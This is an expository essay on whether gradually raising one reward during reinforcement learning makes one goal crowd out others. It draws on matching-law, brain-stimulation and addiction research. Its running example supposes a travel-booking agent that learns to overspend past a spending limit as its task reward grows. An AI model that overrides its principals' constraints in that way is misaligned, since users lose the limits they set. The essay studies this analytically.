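# Effects of gradually increasing reward magnitude on goal dominance in learning agents

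## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts and observes the results, by giving it a numerical reward after it acts. Training makes highly rewarded actions more likely. Engineers use the method on robots, game players and language models, and many of its ideas come from studies of animals that work for food. Designers usually want several things from one agent, so they reward each one, and they can change the size of each reward during training. The question is what happens to the agent's other goals when designers gradually increase one of these rewards.

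For example, a software agent might be trained to book business travel. It earns the task reward for finishing a booking and a fixed reward of 2 for staying under a spending limit. On most trips, it can do both. On a hard trip, every ticket costs more than the limit, so the agent either books anyway and earns the task reward, or stops and earns 2. Training runs for eight stages of 1,000 trips each, and the task reward rises by one each stage, from 1 to 8.

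In the first stage, the agent gets a reward of 2 for stopping on a hard trip and 1 for booking. By the last stage, it gets 2 for stopping and 8 for booking, so from the rewards alone we would expect it to switch from stopping to booking at some point. It might also stop looking for a cheap ticket on trips where one exists, or start using only one website that always works.

Changes in the agent's goals are harder to see, because two agents that overspend in the same way on the hard trips of the final stage may have different goals. One may still give the limit some weight but overspend because the reward outweighs it. In a new job, it would keep to a limit wherever doing so meant giving up little reward. The other may no longer give limits any weight, and would overspend in the new job even where it gained nothing by doing so.

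Rewards in real training also combine several parts. *EnvFactory* (2026) describes tool-using agents whose reward adds two scores for doing the task correctly and subtracts a penalty for needlessly long strings of tool calls. Multipliers called reward weights set how much each part counts. In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a language model gets +2 for a right answer and −2 for a wrong one, plus +1 or −1 for following or breaking a format. A right answer in the wrong format nets +1 and a wrong answer in the right format nets −1, so when correctness and format conflict, the correct answer earns more.

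### Reward, policy, value and advantage

A policy is the agent's rule for acting. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines it as a mapping from situations to the probability of each action. Early in training, the travel agent's policy on hard trips might be to stop with probability 0.8 and book with probability 0.2.

Value looks further ahead than reward. It is the total reward the agent can expect from a situation onwards, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Opening a page of search results earns the travel agent nothing, yet the page has high value because bookings tend to follow from it. The agent has to estimate values from experience, and it corrects them by prediction error, the reward it received minus the reward it predicted. In the simplest case, with prediction *V*, reward *R* and a small step size *a*, the correction is

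$$V \leftarrow V + a\,(R - V).$$

Suppose the agent predicts 1 for a finished booking and *a* is 0.1. If the reward jumps to 8, the error is 7 and the prediction moves to 1.7. The next error is 6.3, and the errors keep shrinking from there. If the reward rises to 2 instead, the error is 1, and the prediction has caught up by the time of the next rise. Over the whole climb to 8, the errors add up to about 70 either way, but a slow rise spreads them over more bookings. Schultz (2024) points out in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* that the same reward produces a positive error after a small prediction and a negative error after a large one. If the agent has come to expect 8, for example, a reward of 7 produces an error of −1.

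For tasks with many steps, Sutton and Barto add the change in predicted future reward to the error. They also distinguish the reward from the reinforcement signal, which is the number that multiplies the update to the agent, so a fully predicted reward that arrives on time can leave the agent unchanged.

The quantity that matters most in training language models is the advantage, which is how much better an action did than the agent's average in that situation. Suppose the travel agent books on half of its hard trips and stops on the rest. With a task reward of 8, its average is 5, so booking has an advantage of +3 and stopping has −3. With a task reward of 1, its average is 1.5, so booking has an advantage of −0.5 and stopping has +0.5. The sign of the advantage determines whether training makes an action more or less likely, and its size determines how strongly.

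Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a value function to estimate the average, while group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to one prompt and uses their mean reward. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) treats GRPO as PPO with a different advantage function. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage in GRPO depends entirely on how an answer compares with the others in its group. If every answer in the group earns 8, every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's rewards, a form of reward normalisation that can prevent a rise in reward magnitude from affecting the update.

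### What "reward" means in three fields

In machine learning, a reward is a number that the agent need not enjoy or even notice. Sutton and Barto build on the reward hypothesis, which holds that goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of these numbers. This assumption is useful for designing algorithms, but it can't settle anything here, because the dispute is over whether an agent's goals follow the size of its rewards.

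In conditioning research, a reward is something that an animal seeks out and makes an effort to get, such as a food pellet. Reinforcement is the resulting strengthening of behaviour, and it can occur without any choice being rewarded. In Pavlovian experiments, for example, food strengthens a response even though it arrives whatever the animal does.

Neuroscientists also distinguish the pellet from the brain activity it causes. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, argue that machine-learning "rewards" would be better called reward signals, because they resemble the brain activity rather than the pellet. The resemblance is imperfect, since Sutton and Barto doubt that the brain contains one master signal, and the fast responses of dopamine neurons track prediction error more closely than reward itself. *Reward processing differences in autism* notes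 that "reward" can mean either a pleasant experience or the event that causes one. *Distinct cholinergic circuits underlie discrete effects of reward on attention* divides reward into pleasure, learning and motivation, which are connected but separable, so a rat that works harder for a pellet may not enjoy it more.

These differences affect what "eight times larger" means. In a program, a reward of 8 is eight times a reward of 1, but a monkey does not value eight times the juice eight times as much. Schultz reports that the curve of subjective value is often S-shaped, steep in the middle and flatter at the ends, and that the same physical difference in juice produces a stronger dopamine response on the steep part.

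### Dominance, narrowing and crowding out

Goal dominance is the degree to which an agent pursues one goal over others when they conflict. Its two measures are choice share, the fraction of conflicts in which the agent chooses that goal, and sacrifice, how much the agent will give up for it. If the travel agent books 90 of 100 trips on which booking conflicts with staying within budget, the booking goal has a choice share of 90%. To measure sacrifice, an experimenter could raise the penalty for overspending until the agent stops booking. The agent's success on trips where the two goals agree is not evidence of dominance.

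Narrowing is a fall in the variety of behaviour, either within one activity or across activities. One common measure is entropy, which is highest when an agent spreads its choices evenly. An agent that uses four booking websites equally often has an entropy of 2 bits. If it makes 97% of its bookings on one site and 1% on each of the others, its entropy drops to about 0.24 bits.

Crowding out occurs when one reward causes an agent to pursue another less, even though the second reward has not changed. Throughout training, the agent receives a reward of 2 for keeping to the spending limit. If it keeps to the limit less often because the task reward for bookings has increased, the task reward has crowded out the limit reward. A decline caused by cutting the limit reward to 1 would not count as crowding out.

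People often run the three together, and each can occur alone:

- *Dominance alone.* An agent puts the limit first from its first day and never books over it. It still finishes ordinary trips in as many ways as ever. The limit dominates, but nothing has fallen.
- *Narrowing alone.* The agent moves all its bookings to one website. It stops on hard trips exactly as often as before, and at the same cost.
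- *Crowding out alone.* The agent used to stop on 80 of 100 hard trips. After a rise in the task reward it stops on 50. The limit has lost ground to an outside cause, yet neither goal now dominates, and the mix of stopping and booking is more varied than it was.

Designers sometimes try to build goal dominance into the reward. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to produce scientific ideas and ranks five primary objectives, such as feasibility, above a set of secondary ones. Once an idea meets at least four of the five, only the primary objectives count towards its reward; below that, every objective counts. This formula does not reliably enforce the ranking, because an idea that meets three primary objectives and all the secondary ones earns more than an idea that meets every objective. Dominance therefore has to be measured in the agent's behavior, since the designer's intention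 is a poor guide to it.

### Four factors in one schedule

An escalating reward is a schedule in which the magnitude of one reward rises in steps over training. It belongs to a wider family that *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calls reward curricula, in which the learning signal changes during training. It differs from shaping, an animal-training technique in which the trainer changes which behaviour earns the reward and may keep its size constant.

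An agent that comes off an escalating schedule differs from one that trained on a constant reward of 1 in four ways. Its final reward is larger. It has had more reward in total. If the extra stages came on top of ordinary training, it has also trained for longer. And it met the magnitudes in a particular order, smallest first. Any of these could explain a change in its behaviour, and only the last has to do with the rise being gradual. Separating them takes several agents on different schedules:

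| Schedule | Task reward by stage | Trips | Final reward | Total on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual rise | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 8,000 | 8 | 36,000 |
| Shuffled | 5, 2, 7, 1, 6, 3, 4, 8 | 8,000 | 8 | 36,000 |
| Jump | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8,000 | 8 | 36,000 |
| Constant, high | 8 throughout | 8,000 | 8 | 64,000 |
| Constant, high, short | 8 throughout | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 |
| Constant, middling | 4.5 throughout | 8,000 | 4.5 | 36,000 |

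The gradual and shuffled schedules contain the same eight magnitudes for the same number of trips and both end on 8, so a difference between their results comes from order. One shuffle might be odd by chance, so a careful experimenter would run many. The jump schedule is the more natural comparison but a slightly worse control, because its agent spends 4,000 trips at the top reward and the gradual agent only 1,000. The constant schedules address the remaining factors, but only jointly. Total reward in these runs is magnitude times trips, so no two runs can differ in just one of the three.

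The totals in the table assume that the agent finishes every trip. An agent that stops on hard trips earns less, so the experimenter has to record what each agent actually collected. The experimenter should then test all the agents on the same hard trips with learning switched off, so that any difference between them comes from their earlier training.

Researchers already use the order control to test whether a network learns better from easy examples first. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained over 25,000 image classifiers. In each comparison the training set grew on the same schedule, but examples were added easy-first, hard-first or in random order. On standard benchmarks random order did as well as the others or better, so any benefit came from the growing training set and not from the order. Easy-first training did help when training time was limited or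 the labels were noisy. These results are about the difficulty of images and don't carry over to rewards, but the same design can be applied to rewards. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) gives a reason to track results throughout training. Random order matched the curriculum's best score at most steps, but one random-order epoch produced no working model in fifteen attempts, which never happened under the curriculum.

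Experiments that vary how fast a reward changes can easily also vary how much it changes. In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) trained language models to use tools, with one reward for correct format and another for correct tool calls. They shifted the emphasis towards correctness either abruptly, after 30 training steps, or smoothly over the whole run. The smooth version scored higher on a tool-use benchmark for all three models they tried (45.7% against 38.9% for the smallest), and they concluded that abrupt shifts may do harm. But the abrupt schedule ended with a range of possible correctness rewards twelve times as wide as the range for format, while the smooth one started with equal ranges and ended at three to one, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the change's speed from that of its size.

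### The claim as a chain of premises

The worry about escalating rewards is that they slowly produce an agent with one goal that overrides the rest. Getting there takes five premises.

1. A larger relative reward takes a larger share of behaviour. As bookings come to pay more than the limit does, the travel agent books on more of its hard trips. Psychologists have a formula for such splits, the matching law.
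2. The larger reward also narrows behaviour. The agent uses fewer ways of booking and does fewer things besides booking.
3. A gradual rise does this differently from a jump. After seven small steps the agent ends up somewhere that one large step to the same reward, with the same total and the same training, would not have taken it.
4. Dominance in behaviour becomes dominance in goals. The agent carries its preference for finishing into new jobs, and keeps it when finishing no longer pays more.
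5. The same holds for capable AI agents, as well as for the pigeons, rats and small networks that supply much of the evidence.

The premises can fail separately, with different consequences. If a gradual rise in reward had the same effect as a jump, there would still be reason to worry about large rewards, but not about raising them slowly in particular. If the rise changed the travel agent's behaviour but not its goals, an engineer could repair the agent by lowering the task reward again.

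That step doesn't always follow, because an agent can pursue something other than what its rewards favour. *Reward Function Design*, an essay on the alignment of AI systems, gives the example of people who refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The brain's reward function would score the drug as good, but these people act on their learned sense of value, which scores it as bad.

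## How reward size divides behaviour between goals

Psychologists have studied the first premise, that a relatively larger reward takes a larger share of behaviour, since 1961. That year, Richard Herrnstein gave three hungry pigeons two keys to peck for food. Each key ran on a variable-interval schedule: food became available after an unpredictable wait, and the next peck collected it. The longer a bird stays away from such a key, the more likely food is to be waiting there, so a bird gets more food by visiting both. In most conditions, pecks could not produce food within 1.5 seconds of a switch, because pigeons otherwise tend to switch rapidly between the keys.

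The birds divided their pecks in the same proportions as the food they collected. When one key paid about twice as often as the other, it got about twice as many pecks. Poling, Edwards and colleagues (2011), in *The Matching Law*, give Herrnstein's formula for this:

$$\frac{B_1}{B_1+B_2} = \frac{R_1}{R_1+R_2}$$

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the numbers of pecks on the two keys, and *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the numbers of food deliveries they produced. This is strict matching, and it concerns how often rewards come. Later researchers added terms for size and delay, and allowed for animals that depart from strict matching in regular ways. When the two rewards come equally often and equally soon, the generalised law reduces to

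$$\frac{B_1}{B_2} = b\left(\frac{M_1}{M_2}\right)^{s}$$

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the responses or time that go to each goal, and *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the magnitudes of the two rewards. The bias, *b*, is a constant preference unrelated to reward size, such as a rat's preference for the lever that is easier to press, and it equals 1 when there is no such preference. The sensitivity, *s*, is how strongly a difference in reward size affects behaviour. At *s* = 1 behaviour divides exactly as the reward sizes do, and at *s* = 0 reward size has no effect. Between these values behaviour divides more evenly than the reward sizes do, which psychologists call undermatching.

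Suppose two rewards start out equal, there is no bias, and the first reward doubles three times while the second stays as it was:

| Magnitude ratio, first to second | First goal's share, *s* = 1 | Second goal's share, *s* = 1 | First goal's share, *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 59% |
| 4 | 80% | 20% | 67% |
| 8 | 89% | 11% | 74% |

With full sensitivity, the second goal's share of behaviour drops from half to about a ninth, although its own reward never changed. With *s* = 0.5, its share drops to about a quarter.

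An animal could give a goal a smaller share of its behaviour without doing less for it, if it did more in total. Herrnstein proposed in 1970 that animals mostly can't do this. In his version of the law, an animal has a fixed capacity for responding, and everything it might do competes for that capacity, including grooming and looking around. If the same idea applies to magnitude, three equal attractions (the first reward, the second, and everything else) would each get a third of the animal's responses. If the first reward were then made eight times larger, it would take 80% and the other two would fall to 10% each. The larger reward would crowd out the others by reducing the number of responses they get as well as their share. Poling and colleagues report continuing disagreement about this version of the law. A 1988 review judged that experiments had refuted it, while a 2005 review found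 that it fit quite well.

### What experiments find for sensitivity

Early experiments suggested that reward size affects behaviour much as reward frequency does. Maguire (2007), in *Sensitivity of Preference to Reinforcement Amount Depends Upon the Method Used*, lists reports of matching for amounts of grain in pigeons, brain stimulation in rats and cocaine in monkeys. Later results were more mixed, and Poling and colleagues call the findings on magnitude "rather inconsistent". *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* gives a typical animal sensitivity to frequency of about 0.8. Sensitivity to magnitude tends to be lower.

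Landon, Davison and Elliffe (2003), in *Concurrent Schedules*, offer an explanation for why reward size affects overall preference less than reward frequency does. They trained five pigeons on five ratios of reward size, and the generalised law described the birds' overall preferences well. Just after each reward, a bird would favour one key for a while, and this burst of preference was stronger and longer after a large reward. If one key gives rewards more often, it produces more of these bursts. If it only gives larger rewards, both keys produce the same number of bursts, which differ only in strength and length, so overall preference shifts less.

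The form of the equation fits the limited evidence reasonably well. *Testing the linearity and independence assumptions of the generalized matching law* (2011) pooled five studies that used at least four size ratios, and six that varied size and frequency together. The law accounted for 77.1% of the variance in the first set and 90.1% in the second. It is less clear whether *s* is constant. Elliffe, Davison and Landon (2008) found that pigeons' sensitivity to reward size changed with the relative frequency of the rewards, and concluded that size and frequency don't act independently. *The matching law and effects of reinforcer rate and magnitude on choice* found no significant interaction between size and frequency while preferences were still shifting. Sensitivity measured under one arrangement is therefore a rough guide to sensitivity under another.

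The effect of reward size also depends on whether the animal can choose between sizes. *Comparing Common Procedures Used to Manipulate Reinforcer Magnitude* (Yencha, 2021) reviews earlier work and reports the most systematic effects where the animal's own responses determine which size it gets. Results are mixed where the experimenter changes the size regardless of what the animal does. In one of the reviewed experiments (Neuringer, 1967), pigeons preferred a key that usually led to longer access to grain over one that always gave two seconds. But once a bird had chosen, it pecked no faster for a long meal than for a short one.

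An escalating reward combines these arrangements. The designers raise the reward regardless of what the agent does, but at each stage the agent can still choose between the growing reward and the fixed one. Based on the animal evidence, such an agent seems more likely to change what it chooses than how fast it works after choosing.

Animals will, however, work harder for a larger reward. Hailwood, Heath and colleagues (2018), in *Validation and optimisation of a touchscreen progressive ratio test of motivation*, had 24 rats touch a screen for food, and raised the number of touches required after every reward. On one schedule the requirement went 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on. The rats worked up to a higher requirement on days when each reward was three pellets than on days when it was one. There was no rival reward, so this measures how much work an animal will do for a goal, not the goal's share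 of choices.

### No term for history

The formula uses the reward magnitudes currently on offer. If their ratio is 8, the predicted split is the same whether the reward reached its current size in one jump, in seven small steps or through the same steps in shuffled order.

This is weak evidence that the path makes no difference, because researchers hold each pair of rewards constant until behaviour settles and fit the formula to the settled part. Landon and colleagues ran each condition for 65 sessions and analysed the last 50. Any temporary effect of a gradual rise would mostly fall in the early sessions, which they left out. A permanent effect would show up as a different bias or sensitivity, but only in a comparison of animals that had reached the same magnitudes by different routes.

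Maguire describes a comparison of this kind that Mazur and Logue made in 1978, although they varied delay instead of size. Their pigeons chose between a small, early portion of grain and a large, late one. Control birds faced this choice from the start and took the small portion almost every time. For the other birds, both portions were equally late at first, so they took the large one. The experimenters then gradually brought the small portion forward over 11,000 choices, until both groups faced the same options. The birds with the gradual history still chose the large portion much more often than the controls did, and more often than the matching law predicts. But they had also made thousands of extra choices and had begun with a strong habit of taking the large portion. The result therefore shows that history affects choice, but not that the gradual change was responsible.

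Maguire's own experiments suggest that the pace of change matters too. In the first, with four pigeons, the ratio of food amounts changed from one part of a session to the next, in random order and without a signal. After 60 sessions, the birds still ignored the ratio. The next experiment held it at 7 to 1 or 1 to 7 until behaviour settled, and all four birds shifted towards the larger amount within six sessions. In the last experiment, the ratio switched unpredictably between sessions, and the birds took about 30 sessions to begin following it. Pace may not be the whole explanation, because the constant ratios were more extreme than those in the first experiment, which never went beyond 5 to 1, and the birds had more experience by then. Still, an agent that spends too little time at each magnitude may hardly respond to the differences between them.

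### Where sharing breaks down

Variable-interval schedules encourage animals to share their time, since a neglected key builds up a chance of paying. On a ratio schedule, each response has a fixed chance of paying, and a neglected option gets no better while the animal is away. Suppose the chance is the same for both goals. The number of rewards from each goal is then proportional to the behaviour it gets, so *R*₁/*R*₂ = *B*₁/*B*₂. If we put this into the law with full sensitivity to both frequency and size, we get

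$$\frac{B_1}{B_2} = \frac{R_1}{R_2}\cdot\frac{M_1}{M_2} = \frac{B_1}{B_2}\cdot\frac{M_1}{M_2}.$$

Unless the magnitudes are equal, no division of behaviour between the two goals satisfies this equation, so the animal can match only by choosing one goal exclusively. Even with undermatching, the larger reward still gets most of the behaviour. With a sensitivity of 0.8 to frequency and 0.5 to size, *B*₁/*B*₂ equals (*M*₁/*M*₂) to the power 2.5. A reward twice as large gets 85% of behaviour, and one eight times as large gets more than 99%.

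Poling and colleagues say that no version of the matching equation adequately describes behaviour when subjects make one choice at a time and see the result before choosing again. Animals typically choose only the option that delivers a reward sooner, while people often choose the option with the largest total reward nearly every time.

The travel agent's hard trips are choices of this kind, because stopping always earns 2 and booking always earns the task reward. Under strict matching, the agent would book on 33% of hard trips in the first stage, rising smoothly to 80% in the last. If it always took the larger reward, it would book on none of them in the first stage and all of them from the third, and the five later rises would not change how often it booked. A gradual rise in reward can thus produce a sudden change in behaviour. How sudden the change is depends on the learning algorithm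 and can't be determined from the pigeon results.

A heavy penalty for switching can also produce near-exclusive choice, even on interval schedules. Maguire describes an experiment by Shull and Pliskoff that imposed a 20-second delay after every switch. The rats chose one option almost exclusively, although the matching law predicted a two-to-one split. If switching tasks is heavily penalised, one goal can dominate without an especially large reward.

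### Substitutes, complements and closed economies

The experiments so far mostly offered the same kind of reward for both options. Economists call goods substitutes when one can replace the other, and complements when people use them together, like cars and petrol. Matching is plausible when the rewards are substitutes, but when they are complements, raising one can increase work for both.

*Economic Demand Theory and Psychological Studies of Choice* (Rachlin, Green and colleagues, 1976) discusses rats with a limited number of lever presses. When the choice was between root beer and another sweet drink, the rats shifted heavily towards whichever began to give more per press. When it was between food and water, the same kind of change shifted their choices much less. A rat that eats more dry food needs more to drink, so extra food does little to replace water. If such choices were forced into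 the matching formula, the sensitivity would be near zero or even negative. With a negative sensitivity, the goal with the growing reward would get a smaller share of behaviour.

Two goals of a software agent can be related in the same way. If the travel agent can't complete a booking without checking the traveller's passport details, a larger reward for bookings should produce more checks. The spending limit is different, because on a hard trip the agent has to give up one goal to get the other. Designers therefore can't tell from the reward sizes alone whether raising one reward will crowd out another. (Drugs and brain stimulation can displace food without meeting the need for it, so competition for an animal's time doesn't require a good substitute either.)

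Hursh (1980), in *Economic Concepts for the Analysis of Behavior*, adds that results depend on whether the animal can also get the reward outside the experiment. Most matching experiments use an open economy, in which the experimenter tops up the animal's food after the session, so it can earn little and still have enough to eat. In a closed economy, the animal has to earn all its food in the experiment. For example, a rat that needs 60 pellets a day has to earn 60 rewards at one pellet each, but only 15 at four pellets each. The larger reward therefore leads to less work and leaves more time for other things. Hursh concludes that no simple choice rule such as matching can account for all choice.

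### A smaller share or a lost drive

When a goal's share of behaviour falls from 50% to 11%, the animal may want that reward as much as before but be choosing a better one. By the matching formula, the share returns to 50% as soon as the rewards are equal again. Maguire's pigeons behaved much like this. When the large and small amounts were swapped, their preference followed the larger amount, and responding recovered on the key that had previously given the smaller one. To show that a drive has been lost, an experimenter has to remove the competing reward and find that the old behaviour stays low.

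Psychologists have run many such tests on people to find out whether rewards make them less interested in activities they already enjoy. In a well-known 1973 experiment, Lepper, Greene and Nisbett promised some nursery-school children a certificate for drawing with felt-tip pens, which all the children liked doing. One to two weeks later, with no certificate on offer, those children spent about 9% of their free playtime drawing, compared with about 17% for children who had received no certificate and about 18% for children who had received one as a surprise. Drawing in order to get the certificate, rather than simply receiving it, apparently reduced the children's interest, perhaps because they came to see the certificate as their reason for drawing.

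Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined 128 experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*. Their main measure was how much people chose to do an activity once the reward had stopped. Tangible rewards reduced it by 0.34 standard deviations on average, while praise and other positive feedback raised it by 0.33. Rewards for good performance also reduced it, by 0.28.

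Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) replied in *Pervasive Negative Effects of Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation: The Myth Continues*. They included dull tasks and found that rewards increased later interest in them. Deci and colleagues had left these tasks out of their main analysis, reasoning that rewards can't reduce interest that isn't there. Cameron and colleagues also classified rewards for performance differently, separating them by what people had to achieve. They found that rewards closely tied to a standard of performance left interest unchanged or raised it.

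The two reviews disagree about less than their titles suggest. Both find a loss of interest when people enjoy an activity and expect a tangible reward just for doing it. This is some evidence that a reward can weaken a motive as well as outweigh it, though the experiments mostly compared a reward with none and seldom raised its size in steps. It is also unclear how long the loss lasts, because many of the experiments measured free choice only once, soon after the reward stopped. An earlier review by Cameron and Pierce (1994) included five studies that followed the same people through repeated sessions before, during and after reward, and found no loss of interest.

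## Satiation, and rewards that escape it

A hungry rat presses a lever quickly for its first food pellets, slows down as it fills up, and then goes off to do something else. This is satiation, in which a reward stops motivating an animal that has had enough of it, and it keeps most natural drives from controlling behaviour for long. Electrical stimulation of the brain can escape satiation, and so can the numerical rewards that engineers use, such as the travel agent's, which is the same for its thousandth booking as for its first.

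### Reward as a return to balance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, put satiation into the definition of reward. An animal's body keeps variables such as temperature, blood sugar and water near a preferred level, the set point. Drive is the combined distance from all the set points:

$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^{*} - h_i|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m}$$

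Here *h*ᵢ is the current level of each variable, *h*ᵢ* is its set point, and *n* and *m* are constants. The reward from an outcome is the amount by which it reduces drive:

$$r = D(\text{before}) - D(\text{after})$$

When *n* is larger than *m* and both are above 1, a big shortfall counts disproportionately more than a small one, and the needs compete. Suppose *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, and an animal is four units short of food and two units short of water. It always takes whichever unit brings more reward, and eats when the rewards are equal.

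| Food shortfall | Water shortfall | Reward for a unit of food | Reward for a unit of water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6.64 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.19 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.12 | 2.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.41 | 1.00 |

At first, food is worth 14 times as much as water, so hunger dominates. After three units of food, the animal is still just as thirsty, but a drink is worth nearly six times as much as before because hunger no longer suppresses its value. In the last row, the reward for eating is negative. Keramati and Gutkin cite similar competition between needs in real animals: hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

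The formula also implies that as a portion gets larger, the reward grows by less and eventually falls. From the starting point in the table, a one-unit portion of food gives a reward of 6.6, a two-unit portion 10.8 and a four-unit portion 12.5. An eight-unit portion would leave the animal as far above its set point as it had been below it, so if it had to eat the whole portion, the reward would be zero. Matching experiments usually keep the animals hungry, which hides this effect.

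An animal can't get around the limit by going hungry on purpose so that it can enjoy eating. With only one need and the same constants, drive is the square of the shortfall. Falling one unit short gives a reward of −1, and eating that unit gives +1. Because the gain comes after the loss, an animal that discounts later rewards loses overall. Keramati and Gutkin prove more generally that, with this kind of discounting, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points over time. Without discounting the result fails, because any two routes to the same final state earn the same total reward, even if one strays dangerously far from the set points.

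The theory is easier to test through behaviour than in the brain. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, which applies it to salt appetite, notes that it is still unclear how to observe the drive function. Neural recordings hint at a signal that anticipates the body's state, but the signal might represent that state rather than drive. The set points may also change, and some theories of addiction hold that heavy drug use shifts them, a process called allostasis.

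Digestion is slow, so the brain has to estimate in advance how much a mouthful will reduce drive. Keramati and Gutkin propose that it relies on taste and smell, and they cite an older experiment with thirsty animals as support. The animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected that key and added a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth for one group and straight into the stomach for the other. The first group started pecking the yellow key, then gradually stopped as their thirst faded. The second group never started pecking it, although the water would have relieved their thirst just as well. In a further test, animals that received water by both routes stopped after the same total amount, whatever the proportions.

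Reward therefore depended on the sensation of drinking, while satiation depended on the water that reached the body. Saccharin also separates sensation from effect on the body, since it tastes sweet but supplies no energy. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals like it because they overestimate that effect. Electrical stimulation of the brain can be rewarding without supplying anything the body needs.

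### Brain stimulation against food

Rats will repeatedly press a lever for short bursts of current to certain parts of the brain. One of the most effective places is the lateral hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that also helps control feeding. Two experiments published in 1965 tested whether hungry rats would give up food for this stimulation.

In *Food versus Intracranial Self-Stimulation Reinforcement in Food-Deprived Rats*, Spies let hungry rats choose between food and brain stimulation. Those with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus chose the stimulation.

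In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (Routtenberg and Lindy, 1965), rats could press for food during only one hour a day, and in that hour they also had a lever for brain stimulation. Rats with hypothalamic electrodes spent the hour stimulating themselves and went hungry. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, further forward in the brain, also found stimulation rewarding, but they still ate.

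Rats will starve for brain stimulation only with some electrode sites, and the feeding arrangement matters too, though these results are often retold without those limits. A rat that can eat for one hour a day can't make up for a missed meal later. *On the neural computation of utility: implications from studies of brain stimulation reward*, a book chapter, reports that stimulation readily replaces food and water in an open economy, where rats get extra food after the session. In a closed economy, demand for food and demand for stimulation change differently as each reward requires more work.

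The connection with feeding may help explain why the site matters. In *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962), every rat that ate when its hypothalamus was stimulated also pressed at a high rate for the stimulation, and food deprivation often made the rats press much more. *Runway performance of rats for brain stimulation or food reward* found that hunger made rats run faster towards stimulation, and that stimulation before the trial inhibited their running for food. At such sites, hunger increases the appeal of both food and the stimulation that competes with it.

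Stimulation is still a reward of limited size. Conover and Shizgal (1994), in *Competition and Summation between Rewarding Effects of Sucrose and Lateral Hypothalamic Stimulation*, had rats choose between a fixed squirt of sugar solution into the mouth and a train of electrical pulses. They varied the number of pulses and drained the sugar from the stomach through a tube so that the rats didn't fill up. In *On the neural computation of utility* (1996), Shizgal and Conover describe one rat that almost always took the sugar when there were few pulses, took the stimulation when there were many, and found the two about equally attractive at 43 pulses. When sugar was available, the rat passed up trains of 34 and 38 pulses that it would have worked for if nothing else had been on offer.

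The rat could also add the two rewards. When the experimenters paired the sugar with a 43-pulse train, the competing train had to rise from 48 pulses to 68 before the rat gave up the pair. Shizgal and Conover conclude that the brain converts sugar and stimulation into a common currency before it chooses between them. If so, the strength of the current works like any other reward magnitude, so a strong reward can still win over a weak one that never satiates, even if the strong one does satiate.

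The difference appeared when the experimenters changed the rats' needs. Depleting a rat of salt made salty water more valuable but left the value of stimulation roughly the same. In *Differential Effects of Postingestive Feedback on the Reward Value of Sucrose* (1994), Conover and Shizgal offered rats a choice between stimulation alone and the same stimulation with sugar. While the stomach drain was open, one rat preferred the combination throughout a 30-minute session. With the drain closed, the rats swallowed and kept about 30 millilitres on average, a huge meal for a rat, and the first rat's preference disappeared. Two other rats came to prefer stimulation alone. But after the same heavy meals, the rats worked for stimulation alone about as hard as before.

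Shizgal and Conover explain this by proposing that the brain adjusts the value of each food to the body's needs before reducing it to a single number, and that stimulation enters after the adjustment. This fits less easily with the earlier findings that hunger made rats press and run more for stimulation. But a long fast is a different manipulation from a full stomach, and running speed may reflect general arousal as well as the value of the reward. It is therefore safer to claim only that fullness does not reduce the value of stimulation, since other bodily states may still affect it.

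### A drug that learning cannot cancel

Satiation reduces a reward's current value. Learning separately limits how far an animal's estimate of the reward can rise over its lifetime, because prediction errors raise the estimate only until it is accurate. For example, the learned value of a reward of 8 settles at 8, even if the reward may continue to attract the animal indefinitely.

Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), proposed that addictive drugs break this second limit. Many neuroscientists take bursts of dopamine to be the brain's prediction error, and cocaine raises dopamine directly, however well the animal predicted its effects. Redish therefore added a surge, *S*, to the error. If the drug arrives without delay and nothing follows it, his equation reduces to

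$$\text{error} = \max(R - V + S,\; S)$$

where *R* is the ordinary reward from the drug and *V* is its predicted value. The second term in the brackets does the damage. If the surge were merely added to the reward, *V* would rise to *R* + *S* and stop. Instead, the error can never fall below *S*, so every dose pushes the value up a little further.

In Redish's simulations, *R* was 1 and *S* was only 0.025. With those numbers and a step size of 0.1, the learned values grow like this:

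| Times received | Value of a natural reward of 1 | Value of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 2.16 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 3.41 |
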